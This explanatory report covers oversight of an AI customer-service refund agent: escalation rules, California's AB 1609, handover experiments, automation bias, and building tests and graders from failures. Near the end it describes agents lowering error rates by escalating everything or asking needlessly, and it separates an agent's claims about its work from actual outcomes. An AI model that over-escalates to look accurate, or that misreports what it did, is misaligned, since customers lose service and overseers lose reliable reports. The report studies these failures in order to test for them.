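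Written rules largely solved the problem. When Pochampally gave three of the models explicit policies on when to ask, the models followed them with 97 to 100 per cent accuracy. They also decided correctly at all 17 points taken from the retail tasks in τ-bench. The cases were short and the rules clear, so long conversations may be harder, but these models seem much better at following a stated rule than at guessing when a person would want to be asked. None of the three studies tested Claude Fable 5 or GPT-6 Astra, so the newest models may do better.

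### A rule set for the refund desk

The desk can write down its rules, give them to the agent and enforce them in code. The limits below are invented, like the desk's other figures. Code checks the rules in this order.

1. If the customer asks for a person, connect them to a clerk.
2. If the word list or the model's form indicates an injury, a fire, an electric shock or legal action, block the payment and the standard reply, and escalate.
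3. If this refund, or the customer's total refunds over 90 days, exceeds $300, escalate.
4. If the agent attempts anything except asking for evidence, refunding the original payment method or sending a reply, block the action and escalate.
5. If there is still no matching order or usable photograph after one request to the customer, escalate.
6. If the photographs show a different product from the one ordered, escalate.
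7. If the same tool fails twice, or the agent asks the same question twice, escalate.
8. If the agent's corrected confidence is below 0.87, escalate.
9. Send one in twenty of the remaining claims to a clerk at random, to catch mistakes that the agent makes confidently.

The 90-day total in rule 3 catches a customer who splits a large claim into small ones. Under rule 6, the agent doesn't judge one kind of conflicting evidence, though the rule still relies on a model to identify the product in the photograph. The agent may escalate for any other reason, but it can't keep a case that the list requires it to hand over.

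The retailer should record which rule caused each escalation. If clerks find that rule 5 mostly catches customers who mistyped their order number, a better form may solve the problem more cheaply than a clerk.

### The right to reach a person

The first of these rules will soon be a legal duty for large companies that serve Californians. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the 15-minute law, AB 1609, on 28 September 2026, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom Signs 'Common Sense' Bills on Chatbots, Loud Ads and Library Cards* (2026), and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The enacted text, published in CalMatters' *AB 1609* (2026), applies to businesses with more than $500 million in annual revenue nationwide and protects people whose account address is in California. It does not cover services that have a free option, hospitals' communications about care and billing, credit reporting agencies,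 or certain telephone and water services that already follow state rules.

During its regular business hours, a covered company must give customers a simple way to ask for a person on every platform where it provides customer service. It must then make a good-faith effort to connect the customer within 15 minutes or offer a specific appointment within one business day. Once a person has answered, the company must try to keep each further wait under 15 minutes and the total under an hour. The 15-minute limit does not apply to requests made by e-mail, web form or voicemail. The company also must not present a chatbot as human, and must tell customers they are dealing with a chatbot if a reasonable customer would probably be misled.

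The enacted text sets a maximum penalty of $5,000 for a first violation and $10,000 for each later one. Reports differ because PYMNTS gives the first figure and GovBuddy (2026), a site that tracks legislation, gives the second. Only public prosecutors can bring a case. A company meets the good-faith requirement if it uses commercially reasonable standards designed to comply, so missing the 15-minute limit on an unusually busy day would not necessarily break the law.

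The law does not require the person who answers to have the power to change a decision, so a clerk who could only repeat the agent's refusal would apparently satisfy it.

Assemblymember Rick Chavez Zbur (2026), who introduced the bill, argued that automated systems handle routine requests well but struggle with problems that need judgement, flexibility or empathy. He said delays in reaching a person could affect access to medicine, travel and essential services. A district of the Communications Workers of America sponsored the bill. The union also has an interest in protecting jobs, and it describes the law as part of its fight against the replacement of workers by AI.

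Business groups objected to the cost and the rigid limits. Several of the amendments addressed complaints that the state's chamber of commerce and its allies had made in April (CalChamber, 2026).

| Subject | Earlier version | Enacted text |
|---|---|---|
| Time to reach a person | 5 minutes | 15 minutes, or an appointment within one business day |
| Time on hold | Under 5 minutes at once, 10 in total | 15 minutes at once, one hour in total |
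| Hours of service | 8 am to 6 pm | The company's regular customer-service hours |
| Free services | Covered | Excluded if there is a free option |
| Telephone support | Apparently required | Not required of companies that do not already offer it |

GovTech reported that lobbyists had at one point asked for a limit of up to an hour to reach a person. An earlier version, described by the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, would have required companies to estimate the wait and let customers choose between text, e-mail and phone, but the enacted text requires neither.

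In June, CalChamber still opposed the amended bill, arguing that it would raise prices and could make service worse. InternetWorks, an industry group quoted in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1609 (Zbur)* (2026), said the time limits would push staff to work quickly instead of solving problems. It also warned that companies would drop useful chatbots to avoid the duty to provide people. The final text weakens the objection about chatbots because the duty also covers telephone service, so companies could not avoid it by replacing a chatbot with a phone line. The concern about rushed staff remains plausible, but nobody can test it until the law is in force.

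Some dated evidence suggests that customers want a person. The committee's analysis cites a 2024 survey of 594 consumers, in which 81 per cent said they would rather wait at least a minute for a person than talk to an AI assistant immediately. But only about 13 per cent of all respondents would have waited 11 minutes or more, so the law's 15-minute limit is longer than most of them would accept. A businessman's own company ran the survey, and chatbots have improved greatly since then. People may also be less willing to wait than they say.

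In 2025, two US senators proposed requiring call centres to disclose whether a customer is talking to AI and to transfer the call to an American centre on request. No federal effort of this kind had succeeded by June 2026. California's law, AB 1609, guarantees only contact with a person. The GDPR's right to human intervention covers fewer cases but also lets the customer contest the decision.

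## What happens after a case reaches a person?

The person who takes over an escalated case may face an annoyed customer and know little about what the agent has already done. The best evidence on how well people cope comes from an August 2024 randomised experiment on Taobao, the online marketplace of the Chinese company Alibaba. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) analyses that experiment.

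### The Alibaba experiment

The experiment covered 647 customer-service workers and 680,676 chats. For 17 days, 302 workers had an AI agent that handled standard requests, while the other 345 handled everything themselves. Only 5.8 per cent of chats were standard enough for the agent. A worker supervised each of these chats, usually while talking to other customers, and could take over at any time. Monitoring software also handed a chat to the worker if the agent couldn't handle the request or the customer seemed frustrated.

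Across all chats, average duration fell by 3.2 per cent, with no significant change in customers' ratings or in repeat contacts about the same problem within seven days. In the chats suited to the agent, duration fell by 16.8 per cent, but ratings fell by 0.412 points on a five-point scale.

Wang and colleagues sorted 11,069 supervised chats into four groups to find out where the harm arose. They matched each chat with a similar one that a worker without the agent had handled from the start.

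| What happened | Chats | Duration | Repeat contacts | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software handed over a request that the agent could not resolve | 4,879 | 19.1% longer | No significant change | No significant change |
| Software handed over a frustrated customer | 954 | 40.8% longer | Up 6 percentage points | Down 0.928 |
| The worker took over before the software reacted | 1,362 | 9.5% longer | Down 3.2 points (weak evidence) | Down 0.524 |
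| The agent finished alone | 3,874 | 64.6% shorter | No significant change | Down 0.858 |

The paper takes the percentage changes in these durations directly from a logarithmic scale, which makes large changes inaccurate. An exact conversion shows that chats with frustrated customers were about 50 per cent longer, and chats that the agent finished alone were about 48 per cent shorter.

Workers made up for the agent's technical limits, though it took extra time. They did much worse with frustrated customers, which Wang and colleagues attribute to late handovers and less effort from workers. The software tended to detect frustration only after several fruitless exchanges. Workers then showed as much empathy as after a technical handover, but they sent fewer messages (an average of 8.9, compared with 10.0) and did less to find out what was wrong or offer a solution. Wang and colleagues compare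 this lower effort to learned helplessness, in which people stop trying because they expect nothing to work. Workers who stepped in on their own initiative did so earlier, when customers were less upset, and made about as much effort as after a technical handover.

A late takeover also leaves less of the conversation for the worker, so lost motivation may not fully explain the shorter contribution. Pay may also have contributed, since workers earned a quality bonus on the chats that only people could handle but were paid only by volume for the chats suited to the agent.

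The experiment randomly assigned workers to the two groups, but not chats to the four outcomes, so Wang and colleagues matched chats on twelve characteristics, including how upset the customer's first message was. However, a chat counted as a frustrated handover only if the customer showed frustration later, while the matched customer may have stayed calm. Part of the 0.928-point drop may therefore come from selecting the angriest customers. Workers who stepped in early may also have picked chats that they could still save. Few customers left ratings, so the comparison for frustrated customers includes only 446 of them.

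About two-thirds of the total loss in ratings came from chats that the agent finished alone, and less than a fifth from frustrated handovers, when each group's loss is weighted by its number of chats. Better handovers would therefore not have recovered most of the loss. Repeat contacts did not rise when the agent finished alone, so Wang and colleagues suspect that customers disliked the agent's manner more than its answers. An agent from late 2026 may well have a better manner.

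The results are a reason for the refund desk to offer customers a clerk early. A handover triggered by a repeated question will usually happen sooner than one triggered by insults.

### How many clerks the desk needs

Suppose the refund agent escalates 2,000 of the 10,000 monthly requests and a clerk needs 10 minutes for each. That comes to 20,000 minutes, or about 333 hours a month. If each clerk has 130 hours a month for this work, three clerks have 390 hours and will be busy 85 per cent of that time. If each case took 12 minutes instead of 10, the clerks would need 400 hours, and the backlog would grow every month.

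A desk needs spare capacity because cases arrive unevenly. The simplest model of a queue has one reviewer, cases that arrive at random, and handling times that vary widely around their average. In that model:

average time from escalation to decision = average handling time ÷ (1 − load)

The load is the share of working time that the reviewer is busy. With a handling time of 10 minutes, the formula gives these results:

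| Load | Average wait before the clerk starts | Average time until the decision |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 minutes | 20 minutes |
| 60% | 15 minutes | 25 minutes |
| 80% | 40 minutes | 50 minutes |
| 90% | 90 minutes | 100 minutes |
| 95% | 190 minutes | 200 minutes |

Decisions take twice as long to arrive when the reviewer's load rises from 80 to 90 per cent, which takes only 12.5 per cent more cases. If the load is 80 per cent when the agent escalates 20 per cent of requests, a new version that escalates 22.5 per cent will raise it to 90 per cent. The retailer should therefore measure a new version's escalation rate before releasing it.

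A lone reviewer would have to be idle 40 per cent of the time to keep the average wait to 15 minutes, the limit in California's new law. Even then, about a third of customers would wait longer than that. Sharing a queue between two clerks who are each busy 80 per cent of the time cuts the average time until a decision from 50 minutes to about 28. Real waits are often longer than in the model because requests bunch together, for example after a holiday. An hour's delay matters little for an e-mail about a cracked lamp, but injury claims should go to the front of the queue.

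### Does a human check improve decisions?

A clerk can decide an escalated claim from scratch or check the agent's proposed decision. Checking is usually quicker, but it can lead to automation bias, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines as relying too much on automated output and discounting information that contradicts it.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues that shows how strong this bias can be. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the accuracy of inexperienced readers fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent, and that of very experienced readers from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent. The researchers had made up the suggestions,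 so these figures don't show how often doctors follow bad advice from a real product.

The effort it takes to correct an AI also affects whether people do it. In *Bias in the Loop*, 2,784 people checked figures that an AI had extracted from companies' reports on greenhouse gas emissions. They corrected fewer mistakes when a correction took extra work, and when they had a favourable view of AI. A refund screen that approves a claim with one click but requires a written reason for a refusal would make clerks more likely to approve claims.

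On average, people and AI together do worse than the better of the two alone, but better than people alone. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis of experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023, puts the advantage over people alone at 0.64 standard deviations. In more than 95 per cent of the systems studied, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output.

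Two tasks from one of these studies show how much the outcome depends on the person's skill. The AI was right 73 per cent of the time on both.

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. People are worse at spotting fake reviews than at identifying birds, and deciding whether a refund claim is honest is more like spotting fake reviews. A clerk's check may therefore add less than a manager expects.

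These experiments predate current models, and most gave people little chance to learn. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) found in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* that only 10 of the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis included conditions in which participants learned the right answers as they went along. When the AI explained its advice, people and AI together tended to outperform the better of the two alone if people got this feedback (by 0.30 standard deviations, though the true effect could be zero) and did worse if they didn't (by 0.31). No study assigned the feedback at random, so other differences between the experiments may explain the gap. Even so, telling clerks how their claims turned out takes little enough effort to be worth trying.

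Newer experiments have tested how well people find mistakes in AI work. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos. They caught 44 per cent of the errors the researchers had planted and wrongly disputed 10 per cent of the correct ratings.

Suppose a clerk with the same success rate checked 1,000 refund decisions that the agent was confident about, and 30 of them were wrong. The clerk would catch 13 mistakes and dispute 97 correct decisions. Preventing 13 mistakes at $60 each saves about $790, or 79 cents per decision checked. Even if every dispute is resolved correctly, that pays for less than 80 seconds of the clerk's time at $6 per ten minutes. Having a clerk approve every confident decision would therefore be a poor use of money unless the clerk were much quicker or more accurate than this.

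People may also feel confident when they have missed a mistake. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 people write short programs with a coding agent that sometimes made a mistake the supplied tests did not catch. Participants fixed only 28 of 71 such mistakes, even though the researchers had warned them that the tests covered only basic functions. In 79 per cent of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

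Seeing the agent fail seemed to make people more alert, but only briefly. Participants caught 12 of 24 hidden mistakes right after a task in which the agent had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when a faultless task came in between. These numbers are small, and visible failures did not improve detection overall. The retailer could test its clerks by adding old claims with known mistakes to the queue unannounced and counting how many mistakes they catch.

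A more accurate agent can make its reviewers less careful. Dell'Acqua tested this in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* with 181 professional recruiters, who reviewed nearly 8,000 CVs. Recruiters with the better AI read the CVs less carefully and did worse than those with a deliberately imperfect one, according to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026). Reviewers can also make good work worse. In a Yale trial with more than 500 professionals, stronger models produced better work, but the advantage disappeared once a person reviewed it. *Human Review as the AI Bottleneck* (2026), an account of the trial in the newsletter Algorithm & Blues, attributes this partly to reviewers who edited strong work back towards the average.

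Training and instructions may help. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), members of the general public switched to wrong AI advice 9.0 per cent of the time, while American military cadets did so 3.9 per cent of the time. But the cadets' training did not seem to make them more willing to accept correct advice. Arizona State University's *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) describes a field experiment in which loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when encouraged to question the AI's recommendations. A firm that gives such encouragement should count the good recommendations its staff reject as well as the bad ones they accept.

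### When two opinions rest on the same evidence

If a clerk and an agent both rely on the same photograph, a clerk who treats the agent's agreement as independent evidence makes a mistake called correlation neglect. Suppose the clerk starts with no view either way, and the photograph justifies 80 per cent confidence that the claim is true. The agent reads the photograph in the same way and also reports 80 per cent. A clerk who counts this as fresh evidence will end up about 94 per cent sure rather than 80, because odds of 4 to 1, counted twice, become 16 to 1.

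Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, worked out when it makes AI advice harmful. In their model, a person estimates an unknown quantity and loses the square of the error. The strength of evidence is one divided by the variance of its errors. Let b be the strength of what everybody knew beforehand, h that of the person's own evidence and a that of the AI's. Let λ be the share of the AI's evidence that the person already has. The expected losses are:

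- person alone: 1/(b + h)
- AI alone: 1/(b + a)
- person with AI advice: 1/T + 2λa/T², where T = b + h + a

The term 2λa/T² is the cost of the overlap, and it disappears if all the AI's evidence is new to the person. With b and h both set to 1, the formulas give these results:

| Share of the AI's evidence that the person already has | When advice helps the person | When the AI alone does best |
|---|---|---|
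| 25% | Always | a above 2.56 |
| 50% | Always | a above 1.41 |
| 67% | a above 0.67 | a above 1.11 |
| 85% | Never | a above 1 |

When half of the AI's evidence is shared with the person, the AI does better alone once its evidence is 41 per cent stronger than the person's. When 85 per cent is shared, the AI should take over as soon as it is better than the person, and advising the person never helps. In this model, the AI does better alone only because people count the shared evidence twice; a person who allowed for the overlap perfectly would always improve accuracy. The model considers only accuracy, and leaves out the cost of review and the legal and other reasons for keeping a decision with a person.

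*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) found that radiologists mistakenly treated an AI's predictions as independent of their own information and gave them too little weight. On average, the predictions did not improve the radiologists' performance, but extra information about the context of the case did.

People have more chance to find new information in small-business lending. In *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) found that loan officers added more profit beyond the AI's recommendations when they collected and used more "soft" information, which is hard to record as data. Similarly, a refund clerk who phones the courier is likely to add more than one who studies the same two photographs again.

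### What a handover should contain

In a sample chat from Wang and colleagues' paper, a customer had paid 653 but received a refund of only 598. The agent apologised, but when the customer sent a screenshot of the refund, it replied that there was no problem. The worker who took over asked the customer to confirm the order number, found that the refund had left out a service fee, and returned the rest. With a note giving the order number and the two sums, the worker would have seen immediately that 55 was missing.

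For the cracked lamp, the clerk could receive the following:

| Part of the handover | Example | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for escalation | The photographs show a different lamp from the one ordered | Tells the clerk where to start |
| Original evidence | The customer's message, both photographs and the order | Lets the clerk check the agent's reading |
| Actions so far | The agent asked for one more photograph and has paid nothing | Prevents repeated questions and double payments |
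| Promises to the customer | A reply by tomorrow evening | Avoids contradicting the agent |
| Missing facts | Nobody has asked the warehouse which lamp it sent | Shows what new evidence the clerk could find |

The agent should also stop acting on the case, or it might send a refusal while the clerk is arranging a payment. The clerk still needs this summary even if a complete record of the agent's work is available. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) point out in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that agents produce long streams of reasoning, plans and tool calls faster than people can review them. The clerk should be able to open the full record, but shouldn't have to read it to understand the case. Code can fill in most of the table from stored data instead of relying on the agent's own account of what it did.

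It is less clear whether the handover should include the agent's recommendation. In the fact-checking experiment, showing people the AI's estimate made no significant difference on the cases they kept. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) tested an alternative in which a person and an AI judge each case separately and, when they disagree, a second person decides. Using recorded decisions from ten datasets, including ones on skin-cancer diagnosis and fake videos, they calculated that this would be 4.45 percentage points more accurate than giving one person the AI's advice.

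The gain came from people's reluctance to change their minds. When the AI disagreed with them and was right, they adopted its answer only 34 per cent of the time, whereas an independent second person agreed with the AI 71 per cent of the time. But the method was worse at stopping the AI's mistakes. When the AI disagreed and was wrong, people who saw its advice kept their own correct answer 80 per cent of the time, while the second person rejected the AI's answer only 47 per cent of the time. The method did better overall because the AI was right in 77 per cent of cases.

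At the refund desk, the clerk could record a decision before seeing the agent's, and a colleague could settle any disagreement. If the clerk and agent disagreed on a third of claims, as in these datasets, the extra reviews would cost $2 a claim. An accuracy gain of 4.45 points would save $2.67, leaving a net saving of only 67 cents. That saving would disappear if they disagreed on about 45 per cent of claims. Escalated claims are harder than average, so the retailer should try the method on settled claims first.

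### Specialist reviewers or mixed roles

A firm can have some staff who only supervise the agent, or have everyone split their time between supervision and ordinary cases. Alibaba used mixed roles, and this had an unexpected benefit. In chats the agent did not handle, workers who had the agent were 1.8 per cent faster and received ratings 0.091 points higher than those without it. They also switched away from these chats less often, which suggests the agent had freed some of their attention.

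That small gain applied to 94.2 per cent of chats, so it outweighed the loss of 0.412 points on the other 5.8 per cent. If both effects stayed the same size, the overall effect would become negative once the agent took more than about 18 per cent of chats. The refund agent starts work on a far larger share, so the retailer can't count on better service elsewhere to make up for poor supervision.

Wang and colleagues expect specialists to notice frustration sooner and step in more willingly, but also to lose touch with ordinary customer problems and tire of dealing with angry people all day. The experiment had no specialist group, so it did not test these predictions. Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating reviewers and training them to recognise their own fatigue. A compromise in which each clerk supervises the agent for part of the day would fit that advice.

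Experience may be most valuable in settling disagreements. Berger, Analytis and colleagues calculated that when a low performer judges first and a high performer breaks ties, the result is 17 points more accurate than with AI advice. If another low performer breaks ties, the result is about one point less accurate than with AI advice. The retailer could therefore let newer clerks decide first and reserve its best clerk for disputed claims.

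### Keeping the skill to take over

In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), Bainbridge described a problem with leaving people only the cases a machine can't handle. As Mitchell and colleagues summarise it, operators lose their skills and their awareness of what is going on as an automated system does more, so they are least prepared when they have to step in. For example, a refund clerk who no longer sees ordinary damage claims may forget what an honest one looks like.

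Dissanayake and colleagues' coding experiment supports part of this argument. Advanced programmers fixed 57.1 per cent of the hidden mistakes and beginners fixed 16.7 per cent, although the groups had only seven and six people respectively. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. Finding the agent's mistakes seems to take skill at the work itself, which practice in supervising an agent may not provide.

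Less evidence exists on how quickly people lose such skill. One of the 12 people whom Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed said their coding was getting "rusty" because AI wrote everything. Mitchell and colleagues cite research linking AI use to weaker critical thinking, including early evidence of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. None of this measures how a clerk's judgement changes over years of supervising an agent, and Alibaba's 17-day experiment was too short to show such a change.

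New staff may be at greater risk than experienced staff, because they might never acquire the skill. Clerks learn to recognise unusual claims by handling ordinary ones, and the agent now takes most of the ordinary ones. The desk already sends clerks a random sample of the claims the agent was confident about. This sample can also serve as practice, provided that clerks decide each claim before seeing the agent's answer and later learn how the claim turned out.

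A decline in the clerks' skill can also lead to further decline by lowering the escalation threshold. If their accuracy fell from 97 to 92 per cent, the threshold, q − c/L, would fall from 0.87 to 0.82. The agent would then keep more claims, and the clerks would get even less practice. A retailer that finds its clerks' accuracy falling should therefore consider giving them more claims to decide before it lets the agent keep more.

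## How are test suites built from failures, and when should a step change hands?

When the refund agent gets a case wrong, the retailer has to correct it for the customer and prevent the same failure from happening again. To prevent it, the retailer needs a regression test, which is a stored case that every new version of the system must pass. Only five of the 20 teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed had a set of test cases, and four of those built theirs from existing material such as logs and support tickets.

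### From a record to a test

The method has six steps. *Why is “error analysis” so important in AI evals* (Husain and Shankar, 2025) calls the second, third and fourth steps error analysis.

1. Record each run in full: the customer's messages, the model's output, every tool call and its result, and the versions of the model, instructions and code. If a clerk takes over, the record continues until the case is settled.
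2. Take a sample of these records.
3. Have somebody who knows the work read them and note what went wrong, starting with the first failure in each run, because later ones often follow from it.
4. Group the notes by cause and count each group.
5. Turn each important cause into a test with a starting state and a pass condition.
6. Choose a repair, check that the test now passes, and keep the test.

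Husain (2026), in *Automating Error Analysis*, says that teams often mistakenly write their marking criteria before looking at any records. Reviewers with a checklist tend to overlook whatever isn't on it. Husain and Shankar (2026), in *How many examples do I need for an eval?*, advise the expert to read at least 30 records unaided, then let an AI agent search for similar failures, and to stop only when further records reveal nothing new. They suggest reviewing at least 100 records.

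A failure that affects 1 per cent of cases has a 37 per cent chance of not appearing in a random sample of 100 records. *AI Evals*, a longer guide by the same two practitioners, suggests also searching for records with warning signs, such as retries and unusually long conversations, while keeping some random records in every batch.

The guide recommends giving one expert the final word on what counts as a failure, but a second reader can show whether the standard is clear. *Case Study* describes an educational AI project in which two people labelled the same kind of output and agreed less often than chance would predict. The team had not defined a good answer clearly enough, so it rewrote the criteria and labelled the data again. *Product Evals in Three Simple Steps* recommends simple pass or fail labels over marks from 1 to 5, because people struggle to agree on the difference between a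 3 and a 4.

This advice comes from experience, and Husain and Shankar sell a course on it. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that no controlled result shows the procedure improves an agent, and that nobody has tested the choice of 100 records. It still recommends the method because anyone can trace a test back to the records behind it.

### Grouping failures by cause

Researchers have published several lists of the causes of agent failures. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) divides failures into reasoning (such as ignoring an instruction), control flow (such as stopping too early or repeating a step) and action (such as an error while using a tool). *AgentRx* (2026) labels the critical failure in each run, and distinguishes between an agent that departs from a good plan and one that understands the request but plans badly.

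A firm should read its own records before using such a list. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* describes a project whose early list left out the failures that turned out to dominate, although public lists covered related ones. *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* (2026) describes software that derives the categories from a system's own records.

*Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (2026) distinguishes between an agent that had the information but didn't use it and a business that never had the information. This is the most useful distinction for choosing a repair. If the refund agent gives the wrong delivery date although the order contains the right one, the retailer should work on the instructions or the model. A better model won't help if the courier never supplied the date.

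### A refund paid twice

Suppose an auditor compares the payment company's statement with the desk's records and finds that a customer received $48 twice. The customer has not complained. The records of the agent and the payment company show what happened:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:02:11 | The agent requests a payment of $48. Code finds no earlier refund for the order and sends the request |
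| 10:02:12 | The payment company pays $48, but its confirmation never arrives |
| 10:02:41 | The payment tool reports a timeout |
| 10:02:44 | The agent requests the payment again. Code still finds no earlier refund and sends the request |
| 10:02:46 | The payment company pays another $48 and confirms it. The desk records one refund |

The mixed design had code to stop a second refund, but that code failed because the desk recorded a refund only on confirmation, so nothing was on record after the timeout. The rule that escalates when a tool fails twice didn't apply because the tool failed only once. The first error was that code treated "no answer" as "not paid".

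The test recreates that situation, starting with an accepted claim for $48, no earlier refund, and a simulated payment company that pays the first request without answering it. The agent passes if the payment company's records contain exactly one payment of $48 and the desk's records match. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), a survey of agents that run computer networks, recommends simulated tools with fixed responses. In this test, they would make the timeout happen in every run.

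The test checks what happened to the money, not how the agent got there. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* advises grading results because agents often find valid routes that the test writer did not foresee. It also distinguishes the outcome, such as a reservation in a database, from the agent's claim to have made one.

A bad repair could pass this test. If the retailer banned second requests, a customer whose first payment really had failed would get nothing. A second test should have the payment company fail before paying, and require that the customer still receives $48 once. A third should have a customer return identical lamps from two separate orders, and require two payments. This would expose a repair that blocks any repeated sum to the same person.

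The retailer can then compare the possible repairs:

| Repair | Likely effect |
|---|---|
| Code: number each refund, and have the payment company pay each number only once | Repeated requests do no harm |
| Instructions: tell the agent to check the first payment before trying again | Works only when the agent obeys |
| New trigger: send every payment timeout to a clerk | Safer, but 50 timeouts a month would cost $300 in clerks' time |
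| Another performer: have clerks make every payment | Expensive, and a clerk who sees a timeout might also pay twice |

In *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale*, Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues (2026) describe five agents at the bank Nubank. They require every tool that takes an action to be idempotent, meaning that repeating a call has no further effect, because a language model may repeat a call after a temporary failure or an unclear result.

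Before relying on the test, the retailer should confirm that the old code fails it and the repaired code passes. Because the fault was in the code, most of the testing can run without the agent, which makes it fast and inexpensive. One version of the test should include the agent, because it might respond to a timeout by opening a new refund with a new number.

If a failure comes from an ambiguous policy, the policy needs clearer wording. If the agent keeps accepting edited photographs after two attempts to correct it, the retailer should add a trigger that sends such claims to clerks, or give clerks the whole category of claims if code can't recognise the edits.

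### What complaints and escalated cases miss

Nobody complained about the double payment, and the agent did not escalate it. Suppose the agent settles 8,000 requests a month alone and gets 3 per cent, or 240, wrong. If half of these are wrong refusals and a third of those customers complain, the retailer learns of 40 mistakes. The other 120 are wrong payments, which bring no complaints. Escalated cases don't reveal the unreported mistakes, because they include only requests that the agent doubted or a rule caught.

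A test suite built only from complaints would contain no wrong payments, so the retailer could keep adjusting the agent until it paid almost everyone.

The refund desk already sends clerks a random one in twenty of the remaining claims. Out of 8,000, that is 400 audits a month, which cost $2,400 and should include about 12 of the mistakes. Some of the teams Pan and colleagues interviewed similarly sent experts the outputs with low confidence scores, along with a random share of those with high scores.

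The auditor can also be wrong. If clerks, like the agent, make mistakes on 3 per cent of these claims, and their mistakes are independent of the agent's, the two will disagree about 23 times in 400, and half of those disagreements will be the clerk's mistakes. A senior clerk should settle them before anybody counts them as the agent's failures. A convincing forgery could deceive both the agent and the clerk, so the retailer should ask for the lamp back on a few audited claims. The auditor needs the payment company's records to find double payments, because the desk's own records showed only one payment.

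### Tests for handing over too often

An agent could avoid every wrong decision by escalating every case. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (2026), a study of a customer-support agent, warns that a model can lower its rate of invented answers by answering less often, asking more questions or handing over. Gupta and colleagues note that satisfaction usually rises when hard cases and frustrated customers go straight to people.

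The suite therefore needs cases that the agent must finish alone. Anthropic learned this while testing when its Claude model should search the web. It needed questions that called for a search and questions that the model should answer from what it already knew. The refund desk could write its cases in pairs:

| The agent must escalate | The agent must carry on |
|---|---|
| "The lamp gave my daughter a shock" | "The lamp is shockingly ugly" |
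| The photograph shows a different lamp from the one ordered | The photograph shows the right lamp from an unusual angle |
| The customer asks to speak to someone | The customer has already spoken to the courier |
| The refund is $310, above the $300 limit | The refund is $290 and the evidence is clear |

For the right-hand column, the retailer should choose cases that experienced clerks find obvious. It can't use every escalated case in which the clerk reached the same answer as the agent, because many of those handovers were justified when the agent made them. The retailer also needs tests for late handovers. In one, the customer could ask the same question twice, and the agent would pass only if it offered a clerk before the customer asked a third time.

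### Grading by code, people and models

| Grader | Good for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Whether the desk paid once, paid the right sum or escalated | Can reject a valid answer in an unexpected form |
| Person | Whether a damage claim was credible | Slow and expensive, and people disagree |
| Model | Whether a reply explained the decision clearly | Can vary between runs and miss failures |

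Anthropic recommends grading tests with code where possible and a model where necessary, and having people check the model's grading. One test can use both code and a model. In Anthropic's example of a refund for a frustrated customer, code checks that the agent verified the customer's identity and processed a refund of no more than $100, while a model judges whether the agent showed empathy and explained the result.

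Faulty graders can make a good agent look bad. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42 per cent on CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce scientific results. A researcher then found unclear tasks and a grader that rejected 96.12 when the expected answer was 96.124991. After Anthropic corrected such faults and gave the model a less restrictive set-up, the score rose to 95 per cent. Somebody should therefore read a sample of failed runs before blaming the agent.

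A model grader also has to be tested. Husain and Shankar advise having an expert label 100 to 200 examples of each kind of failure. The team puts 10 to 20 per cent of them in the grader's instructions as examples, uses about half of the rest to improve the grader, and saves the other half for one final check.

The check should separately measure the share of real failures that the grader catches and the share of good results that it passes. Overall agreement with people can mislead. If 4 per cent of decisions are wrong, a grader that passes everything agrees with the expert 96 per cent of the time but catches no failures. skills.sh's *Validate Evaluator*, a checklist based on Husain's work, recommends more than 90 per cent on both rates. With only 50 failures in the final check, though, a grader that catches 45 could have a true catch rate from about 78 to 97 per cent.

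If the retailer knows both rates, it can correct the grader's count:

true failure rate = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) ÷ (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

Suppose the grader flags 8 per cent of replies, catches 80 per cent of bad ones and wrongly flags 5 per cent of good ones. The true failure rate is (0.08 − 0.05) ÷ (0.80 − 0.05), or 4 per cent. This is half the share flagged, because most flags are false alarms.

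The correction is useless if the grader's findings never reach the people who decide on releases. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied generated conversations with an agent that took orders for a Singapore coffee brand. In one batch of 100, the automatic release check failed no conversations, while human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. In a set of 220 conversations, the model grader wrote notes about possible bugs in 125, and 114 of the notes described problems with order confirmation or the contents of the basket. But the grader could score only intent, personalisation and brand voice, so it filed 113 of these notes under brand voice. The release check ignored the grader's scores and failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a coded rule.

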